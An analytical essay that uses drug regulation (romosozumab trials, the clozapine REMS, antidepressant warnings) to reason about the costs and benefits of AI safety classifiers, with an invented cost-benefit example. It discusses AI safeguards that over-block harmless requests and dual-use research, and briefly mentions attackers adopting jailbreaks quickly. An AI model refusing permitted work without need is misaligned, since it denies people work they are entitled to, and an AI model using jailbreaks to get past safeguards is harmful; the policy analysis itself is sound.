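In most large drug trials, researchers randomly assign some patients to take the new drug and others to take a placebo or an existing treatment. In both groups, they record all adverse events, meaning any medical problems, whether or not the drug seems to have caused them. Some patients would have had headaches or heart attacks without the drug, so the difference between the groups is the best estimate of the drug's effect.

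One example is romosozumab (brand name Evenity), a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile. Patients receive it once a month for a year. Two large trials tested it in women past menopause. Study 142 compared it with alendronate, a standard treatment, in 4,093 women, who all took alendronate after the first year. Study 337 compared it with a placebo in about 7,200 women, who were younger on average and had a lower risk of heart disease than the women in Study 142.

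Independent experts reviewed the serious heart and circulation problems in both trials. If they couldn't confirm that a death had another cause, it was counted as cardiovascular. Late in the FDA's first review, Study 142 showed more of these problems among women on romosozumab, and the FDA rejected the drug in July 2017.

### FDA's framework, row by row

FDA's reviewers organise their judgement in a five-row table. For each row they set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The examples below draw on FDA's *Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Review(s)* (2019) and EMA's *Assessment report Evenity* (2019), and are not FDA's own entries for romosozumab.

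| Row | What reviewers consider | Example from romosozumab |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects | Fractures cause pain and disability |
| Current treatment options | How well other treatments work, and their drawbacks | Alendronate doesn't work for everyone, and some patients can't tolerate it |
| Benefit | How large, certain and lasting the benefit is | In Study 142, 4.1% of women had a new spinal fracture within two years, against 8.0% on alendronate alone |
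| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether anything can reduce them | In the first year of Study 142, 16 heart attacks against 5, and 13 strokes against 7 |
| Conclusions | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the disease and the alternatives | Approve for women at high risk of fracture |

The top two rows affect how much harm is acceptable in the others. FDA tolerates more risk from a drug for a deadly disease with no treatment than from one for a mild disease with several. It tolerates less risk from preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy. Anthropic's framework has no equivalent of the row on current treatments, where an assessor would compare a broad classifier with a narrower one.

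FDA combines the rows using what it describes as a qualitative and subjective judgement, not a formula. It may inform this judgement with studies of how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit. FDA can still refuse a drug that some patients want if it expects the drug to do more harm than good overall.

In January 2019, FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 1 that romosozumab's benefits and risks supported approval, The Hospitalist (2019) reported. FDA approved the drug that April with a prominent warning. It decided against requiring a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), partly because one might burden doctors and patients.

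### EMA's effects table

EMA puts the main numbers side by side in an effects table, which it began piloting on new medicines in September 2013. The table covers every good and bad effect that influenced the assessors, and Kouroumalis, in *European Medicines Agency experience*, gives one of its aims as making implicit judgements explicit. These are some of EMA's figures for romosozumab after one year:

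| Women who had | Study 142: romosozumab | Study 142: alendronate | Study 337: romosozumab | Study 337: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical fracture | 79 of 2,046 (3.9%) | 110 of 2,047 (5.4%) | 58 of 3,589 (1.6%) | 90 of 3,591 (2.5%) |
| A heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 41 of 2,040 (2.0%) | 22 of 2,014 (1.1%) | 30 of 3,581 (0.8%) | 29 of 3,576 (0.8%) |
| Death from any cause | 30 of 2,040 (1.5%) | 22 of 2,014 (1.1%) | 29 of 3,581 (0.8%) | 24 of 3,576 (0.7%) |

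A clinical fracture is any fracture outside the spine, or a spinal fracture that causes symptoms.

Two simple calculations make these figures easier to compare. The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one of them to benefit, and the number needed to harm is how many must take it for one extra person to suffer a side effect:

number needed to treat = 1 / (risk without the drug − risk with it)

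number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the drug − risk without it)

In Study 142, taking romosozumab instead of alendronate for a year reduced the risk of a clinical fracture from 5.37% to 3.86%, so about 66 women would need to take it for one to avoid a fracture (the number needed to treat). The risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death rose from 1.09% to 2.01%, so one more woman would have one of these events for about every 109 who took it (the number needed to harm). Among 10,000 women, about 151 fewer would have a fracture and 92 more would have one of the cardiovascular events.

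That is only about 1.6 fractures avoided for each extra cardiovascular event. Anyone who thinks a heart attack or stroke is more than twice as bad as a typical fracture would reject the drug on these figures alone. The balance looks better over the longer follow-up, where the number needed to treat falls to about 30 and the number needed to harm rises to about 149, although EMA counted fractures and cardiovascular events over slightly different periods.

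All these numbers are imprecise because few women had the events. The first-year number needed to harm could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 630. In Study 337, the cardiovascular risk was almost the same in both groups. The difference in Study 142 might have been due to chance, or alendronate might have protected the hearts of the women who took it. EMA concluded that it could neither confirm nor rule out the extra risk.

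In June 2019 the EMA's medicines committee recommended refusing the drug, though 11 members disagreed. The company asked for a re-examination, and in October a majority recommended approval for women with severe osteoporosis and a high risk of fracture. Eight members objected, including the two who had led the original assessment.

The approval of romosozumab excluded women who had already had a heart attack or stroke. EMA wrote that later analyses showed this would considerably reduce the extra cardiovascular risk, but its one-year figures for Study 142 don't show a reduction. Without those women, 1.9% of the romosozumab group and 0.9% of the alendronate group had an event, so the number needed to harm was about 97, slightly worse than with them included. This supports the objectors, who argued that nobody had found a group of patients free of the extra risk. Outsiders can check the committee's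 reasoning because EMA published the figures, but they can't do the same for Anthropic's biology classifier.

### After approval

Trials miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval.

Some evidence about side effects comes from spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and others describe a problem they suspect a drug caused. Companies must pass certain reports on to the FDA. Many problems go unreported, and there is no comparison group, so a cluster of reports is usually a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm. Complaints about AI safeguards also miss many problems and lack a comparison group.

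Companies also send regulators periodic reports, and one format, the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report, covers new information about a drug's benefits as well as its risks. For romosozumab, EMA wanted the first periodic safety report within six months of approval. It also required two studies, one on whether doctors followed the restrictions and one using national health records to compare cardiovascular events in women taking romosozumab with those in women on other treatments.

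New evidence may lead a regulator to change a drug's label, require another study or, rarely, take the drug off the market. It can also lead FDA to remove a warning. EMA's *Evenity Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation* lists a 2024 renewal of romosozumab's approval and a safety review in September 2024 that left the terms of the approval unchanged.

### The cost of excess caution

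The FDA's first rejection kept romosozumab off the US market for almost 21 months. If the first-year results of Study 142 were right, about one in 66 of the women who would have switched to romosozumab from alendronate had a fracture that it would have prevented. About one in 109 avoided a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by not taking it, though nobody can tell which women were in either group.

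A regulator can err by approving a bad drug (a Type I error) or rejecting a good one (a Type II error). For a given trial, demanding stronger evidence reduces Type I errors but causes more Type II errors. Drug trials conventionally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5% and are large enough to detect an effective one at least about 80% of the time.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, let the 2.5% limit vary with the severity of the disease. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It assumes that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that both are equally likely before the trial. If *N* people have the disease, the expected harm from wrong decisions is:

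½ × *N* × (*c*₁ × *α* + *c*₂ × *β*)

Here *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug and *β* is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The harm per patient is *c*₁ for a wrong approval and *c*₂ for a wrong rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated *c*₂ from US figures on death and disability among people with each disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The full model also includes harm during the trial, such as the harm to everyone else from waiting for it to finish.

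For a trial of a given size, the model leads to a simple rule. The regulator should approve the drug if

*L* > *c*₁ / *c*₂

where *L* is how many times likelier the trial's results would be if the drug worked than if it didn't. For pancreatic cancer, *c*₁ / *c*₂ is 0.07 / 0.71, or about 0.1. The regulator should approve a drug even if the results fit a useless drug several times better than an effective one, because untreated patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer the ratio is 0.07 / 0.05, so the results must be at least 1.4 times likelier if the drug works.

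Montazerhodjat and Lo then chose the trial size and threshold together to minimise the total harm. These are some of the results:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best limit on approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
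| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 article estimates that the best significance threshold for a drug trial is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and not cautious enough for prostate cancer.

The method can also be used in reverse, to find the values that would justify a given threshold. A trial with the usual 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

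The results depend heavily on the assumed share of candidate drugs that work. If half of all candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, about 22% of those approved under the 27.9% limit would be useless. If only one in ten works, the figure is about 72%, although the model would then set a stricter limit. Regulators could use earlier trials to choose a better starting assumption. FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods treats this assumption as information from before the study rather than a personal belief, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

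Using one value of *c*₁ for every drug is also crude, because some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. The model leaves out the money that patients and insurers would waste on useless drugs. It is a good reason to let the limit depend on the disease, but a weaker reason to choose any particular figure.

### A safeguard as a treatment

If an AI safeguard is a treatment, misuse is the disease and false positives are side effects. In the earlier example of a billion requests, the classifier had to screen about 1.05 million requests to stop one harmful one (its number needed to treat), but only about 1,000 to block a harmless one (its number needed to harm).

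Blocks on dual-use research are side effects too, even when the classifier works as its developer intended. Some cancer drugs harm healthy cells through the same mechanism that kills the tumour, and regulators still count that harm.

The drug model also partly supports cautious AI companies. The worse the threat, the weaker the evidence a company needs before it adopts a safeguard, just as a regulator should accept weaker evidence for a pancreatic cancer drug. But the company still has to estimate the harm the safeguard does, which is *c*₁ in the model. An outsider could also use the company's threshold to infer how it weighs the two harms. A company that blocks 5,300 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one is acting as if allowing the harmful request were at least 5,300 times worse than blocking a harmless one.

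However, stopping a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, because the attacker might have failed anyway or might succeed with another model. A classifier's recall is therefore an indirect measure of benefit, like bone density in the trials of the osteoporosis drug romosozumab. The drug greatly increased bone density, but the trials also counted fractures, because fractures are what hurt patients.

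Companies also lack a control group that could show whether a safeguard prevents more harm than it causes. They could measure over-refusal by switching off a classifier for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. But this wouldn't reliably measure how many attacks the classifier prevents, because attackers would look for the unprotected accounts, and an attack planned on one of them could hurt people in both groups. Even a perfect experiment would take too long. If a safeguard halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need thousands of years of data to detect the difference.

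Attackers adapt to AI safeguards, whereas many diseases don't adapt to the drugs that treat them. Bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics, but attackers can use a jailbreak the same day they read about it online. A classifier's recall can therefore fall sharply soon after a test, while it still blocks as many harmless questions as before. A developer that wants an up-to-date balance of benefit and harm has to keep retesting both.

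A woman with osteoporosis can discuss romosozumab with her doctor and refuse it. If she takes it, she bears the risk to her heart and gets the benefit to her bones. A virologist can't decline a classifier, and most of its benefit goes to other people. This difference is a reason to give a safeguard's side effects more weight than a drug's. Drug regulation has some closer parallels. FDA considers the spread of disease when it assesses vaccines, and the danger to people other than the patient when it assesses opioids. It also tolerates less harm from preventive medicines, which is relevant because nearly everyone a safeguard affects is like a healthy patient.

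A safeguard's benefit is the harm it prevents, which can't be observed directly. The same is true of romosozumab, since nobody can identify which women would have broken a hip without it. But 110 women in the alendronate group had fractures in the first year of Study 142, so researchers could compare that number with the fractures in the romosozumab group. There has been no comparable series of AI-assisted biological attacks, so developers rely on threat models and expert guesses. Drug regulators usually know a medicine's main benefit better than its rare harms. AI developers usually know more about a safeguard's harms than its benefit, because they can count blocked questions every day but may never observe the attack they are trying to prevent.

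## How drug regulators assess their own safety programmes

Drug regulators face a similar problem with their own safeguards. The FDA can allow a useful but unusually dangerous drug under a safety programme that requires, for example, regular blood tests for every patient. It then has to judge how much harm the programme prevents and how many patients it keeps from a drug they need. The programme is a closer parallel to an AI safeguard than the drug is, because it restricts a useful product for safety.

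### What a REMS can require

FDA's name for such a programme is a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Its legal basis is section 505-1 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* reproduces. FDA may require a REMS if it decides that a drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without one. Some programmes involve only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest can require that:

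- doctors who prescribe the drug have special training or a certificate
- pharmacies that dispense it have a certificate
- patients receive it only in certain places, such as hospitals
- patients show that they can take it safely, for instance with a laboratory result
- doctors monitor each patient
- every patient joins a registry

FDA may impose these conditions only if it would otherwise have to reject or withdraw the drug. The conditions must be proportionate to a specific serious risk and, considering that risk, must "not be unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug". FDA must pay particular attention to patients with serious diseases, patients who have trouble getting health care (such as those in rural areas), and patients with functional limitations. This makes it harder to overlook a heavy burden on a few patients when the average burden is light. Within 30 days of imposing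 a condition, FDA must also publish an explanation of how the condition will reduce the risk.

The clause sets no limit on how many patients may lose treatment. "Unduly" requires judging whether the burden is proportionate to the danger, so a worse danger can justify a heavier burden.

The manufacturer must assess its programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and report whether the programme is meeting each of its goals. FDA must periodically ask outside advisers whether the conditions on "1 or more drugs" keep patients safe without unduly restricting access. According to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development, Second Edition*, the law used to require such a review of at least one drug every year. Under either version, FDA could comply for many years while leaving a given drug unreviewed, but it can require changes at any time,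 and the manufacturer can propose them at any time.

Manufacturers don't always want a lighter programme, because restrictions can hinder their competitors. The law forbids manufacturers to use a programme's restrictions to block or delay generic versions of a drug. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) described two bills meant to stop companies from doing this. Jeremy Howard raised a similar objection to Anthropic's limits on AI research.

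### Clozapine and the blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control, which may affect about a third of people with the disease. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) reports that in the trial behind this approval, 30% of patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug. FDA has also approved clozapine for reducing suicidal behaviour. Over two years, 24% of high-risk patients on clozapine attempted suicide or went into hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic.

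Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a steep fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. In a Finnish study from 1977, before routine blood tests, 7 of 16 patients with this condition died. A blood test can reveal the fall early enough for a doctor to stop the drug.

When FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it therefore required regular tests and a registry. It changed the rules repeatedly over the next 36 years:

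| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1989 | FDA approves clozapine with weekly blood tests throughout treatment |
| 1998 | Tests become fortnightly after six months |
| 2005 | Tests become monthly after a year |
| September 2015 | FDA approves a single REMS to replace six separate registries |
| November 2015 | The new computer system has faults, and FDA suspends enforcement |
| February 2019 | FDA enforces most requirements, but not the one for an up-to-date test |
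| November 2021 | A replacement system disrupts treatment, and FDA suspends enforcement again |
| November 2024 | FDA's advisers vote against the main requirements |
| February 2025 | FDA stops expecting anyone to take part |
| June 2025 | FDA removes the programme |

### A rule FDA never fully enforced

Under the 2015 rules, a pharmacy needed authorisation from a central system each time it dispensed clozapine. The system was supposed to check that the doctor was certified, that the patient was in the registry, and that either a recent blood test was acceptable or the doctor had approved treatment anyway. A patient with healthy blood could therefore go without the drug because of late paperwork.

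In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that requiring an up-to-date test result in the system would leave 52% of patients without clozapine. Only about 1% of patients develop severe neutropenia, so almost all of those denied the drug would not have been about to develop it. The FDA never enforced the requirement. In 2021 a new system required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol again, and many of them had technical problems and long waits on the phone. The FDA then let pharmacies dispense clozapine without authorisation.

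This leniency protected patients, but it meant the full programme never ran, so neither FDA nor the manufacturers could tell how much severe neutropenia the programme had prevented.

They couldn't count the lost treatment well either. About 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had treatment-resistant schizophrenia. Even if everyone who received it had that condition, clozapine reached only 12% to 18% of the people it might have helped. The REMS can't explain the whole gap, because clozapine has other serious side effects and FDA had already stopped enforcing the programme. But it may have discouraged doctors from prescribing clozapine, and an estimated 65% to 75% of outpatients were still taking part.

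In a survey for the FDA, 60% of doctors agreed that the requirements for prescribing clozapine had often delayed treatment, and 71% thought they were a burden for most patients. Most also thought that blood tests were clinically necessary, so they weren't simply objecting to the safeguard. Only 196 of the 750 doctors contacted replied. These doctors already prescribed clozapine, so the survey missed those who had avoided the drug because of the paperwork.

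FDA's briefing for its advisers estimated that full enforcement of the clozapine safety programme could have withheld or delayed treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. FDA (2024) withdrew that estimate in a correction and reported instead that special exceptions had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine. The new figure shows how much the programme depended on exceptions but doesn't count the patients who went without the drug.

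### When severe neutropenia occurs

To judge whether the tests were still worthwhile, FDA studied 6,488 new clozapine users in the health system for US military veterans. The danger was greatest at the start of treatment:

| Time on clozapine | Patients at start of period | Cases | Cases per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 6,488 | 13 | 9.6 |
| 3–6 months | 4,324 | 4 | 4.1 |
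| 6–9 months | 3,510 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 9–12 months | 3,051 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–18 months | 2,777 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 18–24 months | 2,406 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2–3 years | 2,100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3–5 years | 1,661 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 5–8 years | 1,058 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 8–13 years | 639 | 1 | 0.4 |

A patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year. At the rates in the table, weekly testing in the first three months takes about 5,400 tests for each case. After two years, when there is roughly one case per 1,000 patient-years, it would take more than 50,000 tests for each case. The 1989 rules required weekly testing for as long as a patient stayed on clozapine.

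The FDA could have seen much earlier that few cases develop after the first year. In a 1993 analysis of the manufacturer's data, 0.80% of patients had developed the disorder within a year and 0.91% within 18 months. The FDA didn't allow monthly tests until 2005.

Some risk remains later in treatment. In the veterans study, about a fifth of the cases that researchers confirmed from medical records occurred after two years. One patient died after 23 days on clozapine. Another died after five years, and that death was possibly related to the drug. The late figures come from very few patients, most of them older men.

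Studies from other countries agree that the risk falls over time but differ on how quickly. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a joint statement by the European Clozapine Task Force, cites a combined analysis of 108 studies in which 84% of severe neutropenia cases occurred in the first 18 weeks. In *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, 1.6% of new users had serious neutropenia by 18 weeks and 2.5% by two years, so about a third of the cases came after week 18. The Japanese study also counted less extreme drops in neutrophil count, which may account for some of the difference.

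How much the tests achieve is also disputed. FDA credits them with cutting the share of severe cases that are fatal from 35–44% to 6% or less. The European statement reports that severe neutropenia was as common before routine testing as afterwards, and puts deaths at one in 7,700 users. Both could be right if testing catches the disorder early without preventing it. But FDA's review found only one study of the risk without monitoring, the Finnish one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

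### The decision to end the programme

On November 19, 2024, the FDA asked its advisers separately about the blood tests, the reporting of results and the training for doctors, because a test could still be useful even if a central computer didn't need to approve every prescription. After 29 public presentations, the advisers voted 14 to 1 that reporting and checking results through the REMS was unnecessary for safe use, and 14 to 1 against the training requirement.

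According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most of these advisers expected doctors to carry on testing, as they do with other dangerous drugs that have no REMS. Some thought a few patients would miss tests but that better access to clozapine was worth it. Several also worried that the programme's focus on neutropenia had distracted doctors from clozapine's other dangers, such as inflammation of the heart muscle. Such distraction would be a countervailing risk to the patients the programme was meant to protect.

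The evidence on testing was less reassuring than the vote suggests. In insurance records from 2010 to 2015, 16% of treatment periods had no blood test in the first six months. The share rose to 20% from late 2015 to 2019 and 22% in 2020–2021. The pandemic may explain part of the last increase but not the earlier one. Testing was incomplete even with a REMS in place, and might become rarer without it.

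Psychiatric News reported that one adviser, Walter Dunn, wanted to keep a simpler version of the clozapine safety programme for the first 18 weeks of treatment. This would have covered the most dangerous period and freed long-term patients from the paperwork. But doctors would still have had to do the paperwork to start a new patient on clozapine, and much of the drug's under-use probably begins with the decision whether to start it.

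FDA announced on February 24, 2025 that doctors, pharmacies and patients no longer had to take part in the safety programme for clozapine (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It formally removed the programme on June 13 but kept the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and still recommended the same blood tests. FDA (2025) expected the change to improve access to clozapine and reduce the burden on the health system.

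### Why the correction took so long

FDA removed the REMS less than seven months after its advisers voted, but almost nine years after the manufacturers warned that full enforcement would leave half of patients without clozapine. The burden clause applied throughout that time and gave FDA a legal reason to reconsider the programme, but it set no deadline for doing so.

The manufacturers' scheduled reports didn't fill this gap. The programme's goals were to educate doctors, inform patients, make sure tests took place, document decisions about low blood counts and keep a registry. Keeping clozapine available was not a goal, so a manufacturer could report on every goal without counting patients who lost treatment. The reports showed that doctors' share of correct answers about the risk of neutropenia rose from 86% in 2017 to 93% in 2024. But FDA couldn't tell from them how often severe neutropenia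 occurred or whether doctors were following the testing schedule, so it had to commission further studies using insurance claims and the veterans' medical records.

Patients and their families continued to campaign against the clozapine REMS. The Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance (2025) credits groups including The Angry Moms and the Treatment Advocacy Center with contributing to the campaign, which Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) calls a "long and determined advocacy effort". Several campaigners spoke at the November hearing, and FDA later acknowledged hearing from patients and carers that the programme could impede access to clozapine.

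The campaign gave FDA a reason to act, the new studies gave its advisers evidence to review, and the burden clause made lost access a legitimate ground for changing the programme. It is hard to say how long FDA would have waited without them. Users blocked by an AI safeguard have no comparable clause to invoke.

### The antidepressant warning

A safeguard can reduce access to treatment even when it blocks nobody. In 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It ordered a boxed warning for under-18s in 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs, but the FDA wanted them to watch young patients more closely.

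FDA had good evidence for the warning. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* recounts that, in randomised trials, children and adolescents on antidepressants were about twice as likely to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those on a placebo. But nobody in the trials died by suicide, and the trials couldn't show what would happen to suicide rates if doctors responded to the warning by treating fewer people.

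*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that antidepressant use fell after the FDA's warnings and the publicity about them, while suicide attempts among young people rose. Attempts rose by about 22% among teenagers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA antidepressant warnings may have led to more teen suicide attempts* (2014). Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

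The main objection is to Lu and colleagues' use of poisonings by psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind, as a proxy for suicide attempts. Psychiatric News (2014) quoted the psychiatrist Mark Olfson's criticism that most suicide attempts by young people don't involve these drugs, and most such poisonings aren't suicide attempts. Stimulant poisonings were also rising for other reasons. If 300 of every 1,000 poisonings were suicide attempts and the other 700 increased to 920, total poisonings would rise by 22% with no increase in suicide attempts.

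Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024) and kept the 11 with designs they considered least open to bias. The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely. Only one of the 11 studies measured whether this happened, and it found no evidence that it had. Several found that young people received less mental health care. According to The Hospitalist, visits to doctors about depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use by 20–50%. Soumerai and colleagues also reported marked increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths after care declined, and called for the warnings to be re-evaluated.

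Studies of this kind usually compare the trend after a warning with the trend before it. This can account for a rise that was already under way, but not for other changes around the same time, a problem that grows with the length of the period. Psychiatric News reported that an earlier study by Soumerai's group compared suicide deaths from 1990 to 2002 with those from 2005 to 2017. Many things besides a drug label could have affected young people's suicide rates over those years.

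Defenders of the warning also dispute how long treatment stayed below its earlier level. *Duty to Warn* cites evidence that antidepressant use recovered within five years and that more young people newly diagnosed with depression received psychotherapy. If this is right, lost treatment is a weak explanation for suicides many years later. But antidepressant use had been rising before the warning, so even after recovering to its old level, it could still have been lower than the earlier trend predicted. One study found that by June 2007, antidepressant prescriptions for depressed young people were 10% below that trend.

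European evidence also suggests that the effect was temporary. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, changed in the Netherlands and the UK at times of heavy media coverage but doubled between 2000 and 2010. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argues that opponents of the US warning misused studies of population trends to claim that fewer prescriptions had led to more suicides.

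The evidence that treatment fell soon after the warnings is stronger than the evidence that this fall caused deaths. But the fall was itself a reason for FDA to find out whether the warnings were helping, especially as the only direct study of monitoring found no improvement. Section 505-1 requires scheduled assessments and consideration of patient access for REMS programmes, but not for a boxed warning on its own. Most of the evidence about the warnings' side effects came from outside researchers, who still disagreed about it 20 years later.

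### European guidance on unintended effects

European regulators have described such side effects in advance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) covers "risk minimisation measures", from package leaflets to compulsory checks of medical tests. Before adding a strict measure, companies and regulators should consider its possible burden on patients and the health system in relation to the risk. The guidance also lists ways in which a measure can change treatment unintentionally. Three of them have close parallels in AI:

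| Effect | With a medicine | With an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Patients move to a treatment that is less safe for them | A blocked user moves to an open model without filters |
| Spill-over | Doctors withhold the drug from people the measure wasn't aimed at and who would benefit | A biology filter interrupts ordinary programming work |
| Non-treatment | Patients go without treatment although an alternative exists | A user gives up although another model could have helped |

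The guidance also mentions patients who stop following their treatment, and those who end up taking an additional medicine.

Regulators should ask for studies of whether measures against major risks work. A company should consider a first evaluation within 12 to 24 months and an overall one within four years. It should define success beforehand, for instance as the share of patients who have a recommended test, so that it can't choose a flattering standard after seeing the results.

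The rules on studying a safety measure's unintended effects are weaker. Under the guidance, such studies "may be appropriate upon request by the competent authority", meaning the regulator. A company could therefore show that nearly every patient had the right blood test without counting those who never got the drug. Serious unintended effects, if found, are a reason to change or drop the measure, but a regulator that doesn't suspect a problem may never ask for the study that would reveal it.

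This version took effect in August 2024 and doesn't automatically apply to older measures, so it is too early to know how often regulators will make such requests. It also allows for new studies after regulators drop a measure. A similar study in the US could check the FDA's decision on clozapine by comparing new prescriptions, blood tests and deaths from neutropenia before and after June 2025.

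## Working out the net effect of one safeguard

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed extending its biology classifiers to all work that might lead to a novel weapon. It wrote that this "could have serious costs to society" because it might hold back useful life science research. The company wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test from society's point of view, and it promised to keep assessing the question. Four months later, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It explained this choice but does not appear to have published a cost-benefit calculation.

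### A formula and an invented example

Over a year, the net benefit of a safeguard is:

net benefit = *p* × *H* × *s* − (*B* + *R* + *V* + *D*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model would lead to a catastrophe in a given year without the safeguard, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *s* is the share of the expected harm that the safeguard prevents. The safeguard's own harms are blocked requests (*B*), lost research (*R*), lost privacy (*V*) and delay (*D*).

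A company already needs *p*, *H* and *s* to estimate the residual risk, *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*), so only the four costs would be new estimates. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report similarly breaks down the risk of models acting against its intentions into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction that safeguards fail to prevent.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

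| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 0.01% × $10 trillion × 50% | $500 million |
| Harmless requests blocked | 10 million × $5 | −$50 million |
| Lost research | 20,000 researchers × 50 hours × $100 | −$100 million |
| Net benefit | | $350 million |

On these numbers, the safeguard is clearly worth having. But the example assumes no harm from lost privacy or delay, and it values lost research only by the researchers' time, which leaves out the benefit to patients. If the safeguard delayed a treatment worth $1.2 billion a year to patients by one month, that would cost another $100 million, as much as all the lost hours.

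The cost of delay depends on what the company would otherwise have done. For Fable 5, the alternative to a broad block was to wait weeks or months for a better classifier. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a week to its users. Holding it back for eight weeks would cost $80 million, while eight weeks of the safeguard in the example would cost about $23 million. If both options protected the public equally well, it would be better to release the model with the broad block, as Anthropic decided to do. But this comparison doesn't justify keeping the block once a narrower classifier is ready.

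### When attackers can use another model

Stopping an attacker from using one model prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help from another. Suppose the safeguard stops half of all attackers, but four in five of those do just as well with a capable open model. The safeguard then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm (50% × 20%). Its benefit falls to $100 million a year, which is $50 million less than the harm it does.

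This assumes that the people the safeguard blocks by mistake can't get help elsewhere. If four in five of them can also get equally good help from an open model, the costs fall to $30 million and the safeguard is worth having again, with a net benefit of $70 million. Displacement therefore makes the safeguard harmful only if attackers can switch much more easily than legitimate users. That is possible, because many patients don't know how to run an open model and some employers may not allow one. But a student with a textbook question can switch more easily than an attacker who needs the best model's capabilities. A company would have to estimate how easily each group can switch.

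Anthropic's Risk Reports distinguish the risk its models add, given other developers' models, from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that considers only the risk it adds may decide that its safeguard is useless, and so may all its competitors. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, there is no comparable open model, and a safeguard costs each company $30 million a year. If only one company adopts it, attackers use the other four companies' models and the safeguard prevents no harm. If all five adopt it, they prevent $500 million of harm for $150 million. A company should therefore work out the benefit both if it acts alone and if its competitors adopt the safeguard too. Cooperation is less useful when there is a comparable open model, because nobody can add a safeguard to copies that attackers already have.

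### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their example values. The ranges for probability and harm come from figures Anthropic has published or cited, and the rest are invented.

| Input | Low value | Net benefit | High value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.0005% | −$125 million | 0.2% | $9.85 billion |
| Harm | $8.5 trillion | $275 million | $28 trillion | $1.25 billion |
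| Share prevented | 10% | −$50 million | 90% | $750 million |
| Cost of each false block | $1 | $390 million | $50 | −$100 million |
| Hours each researcher loses | 10 | $430 million | 300 | −$150 million |

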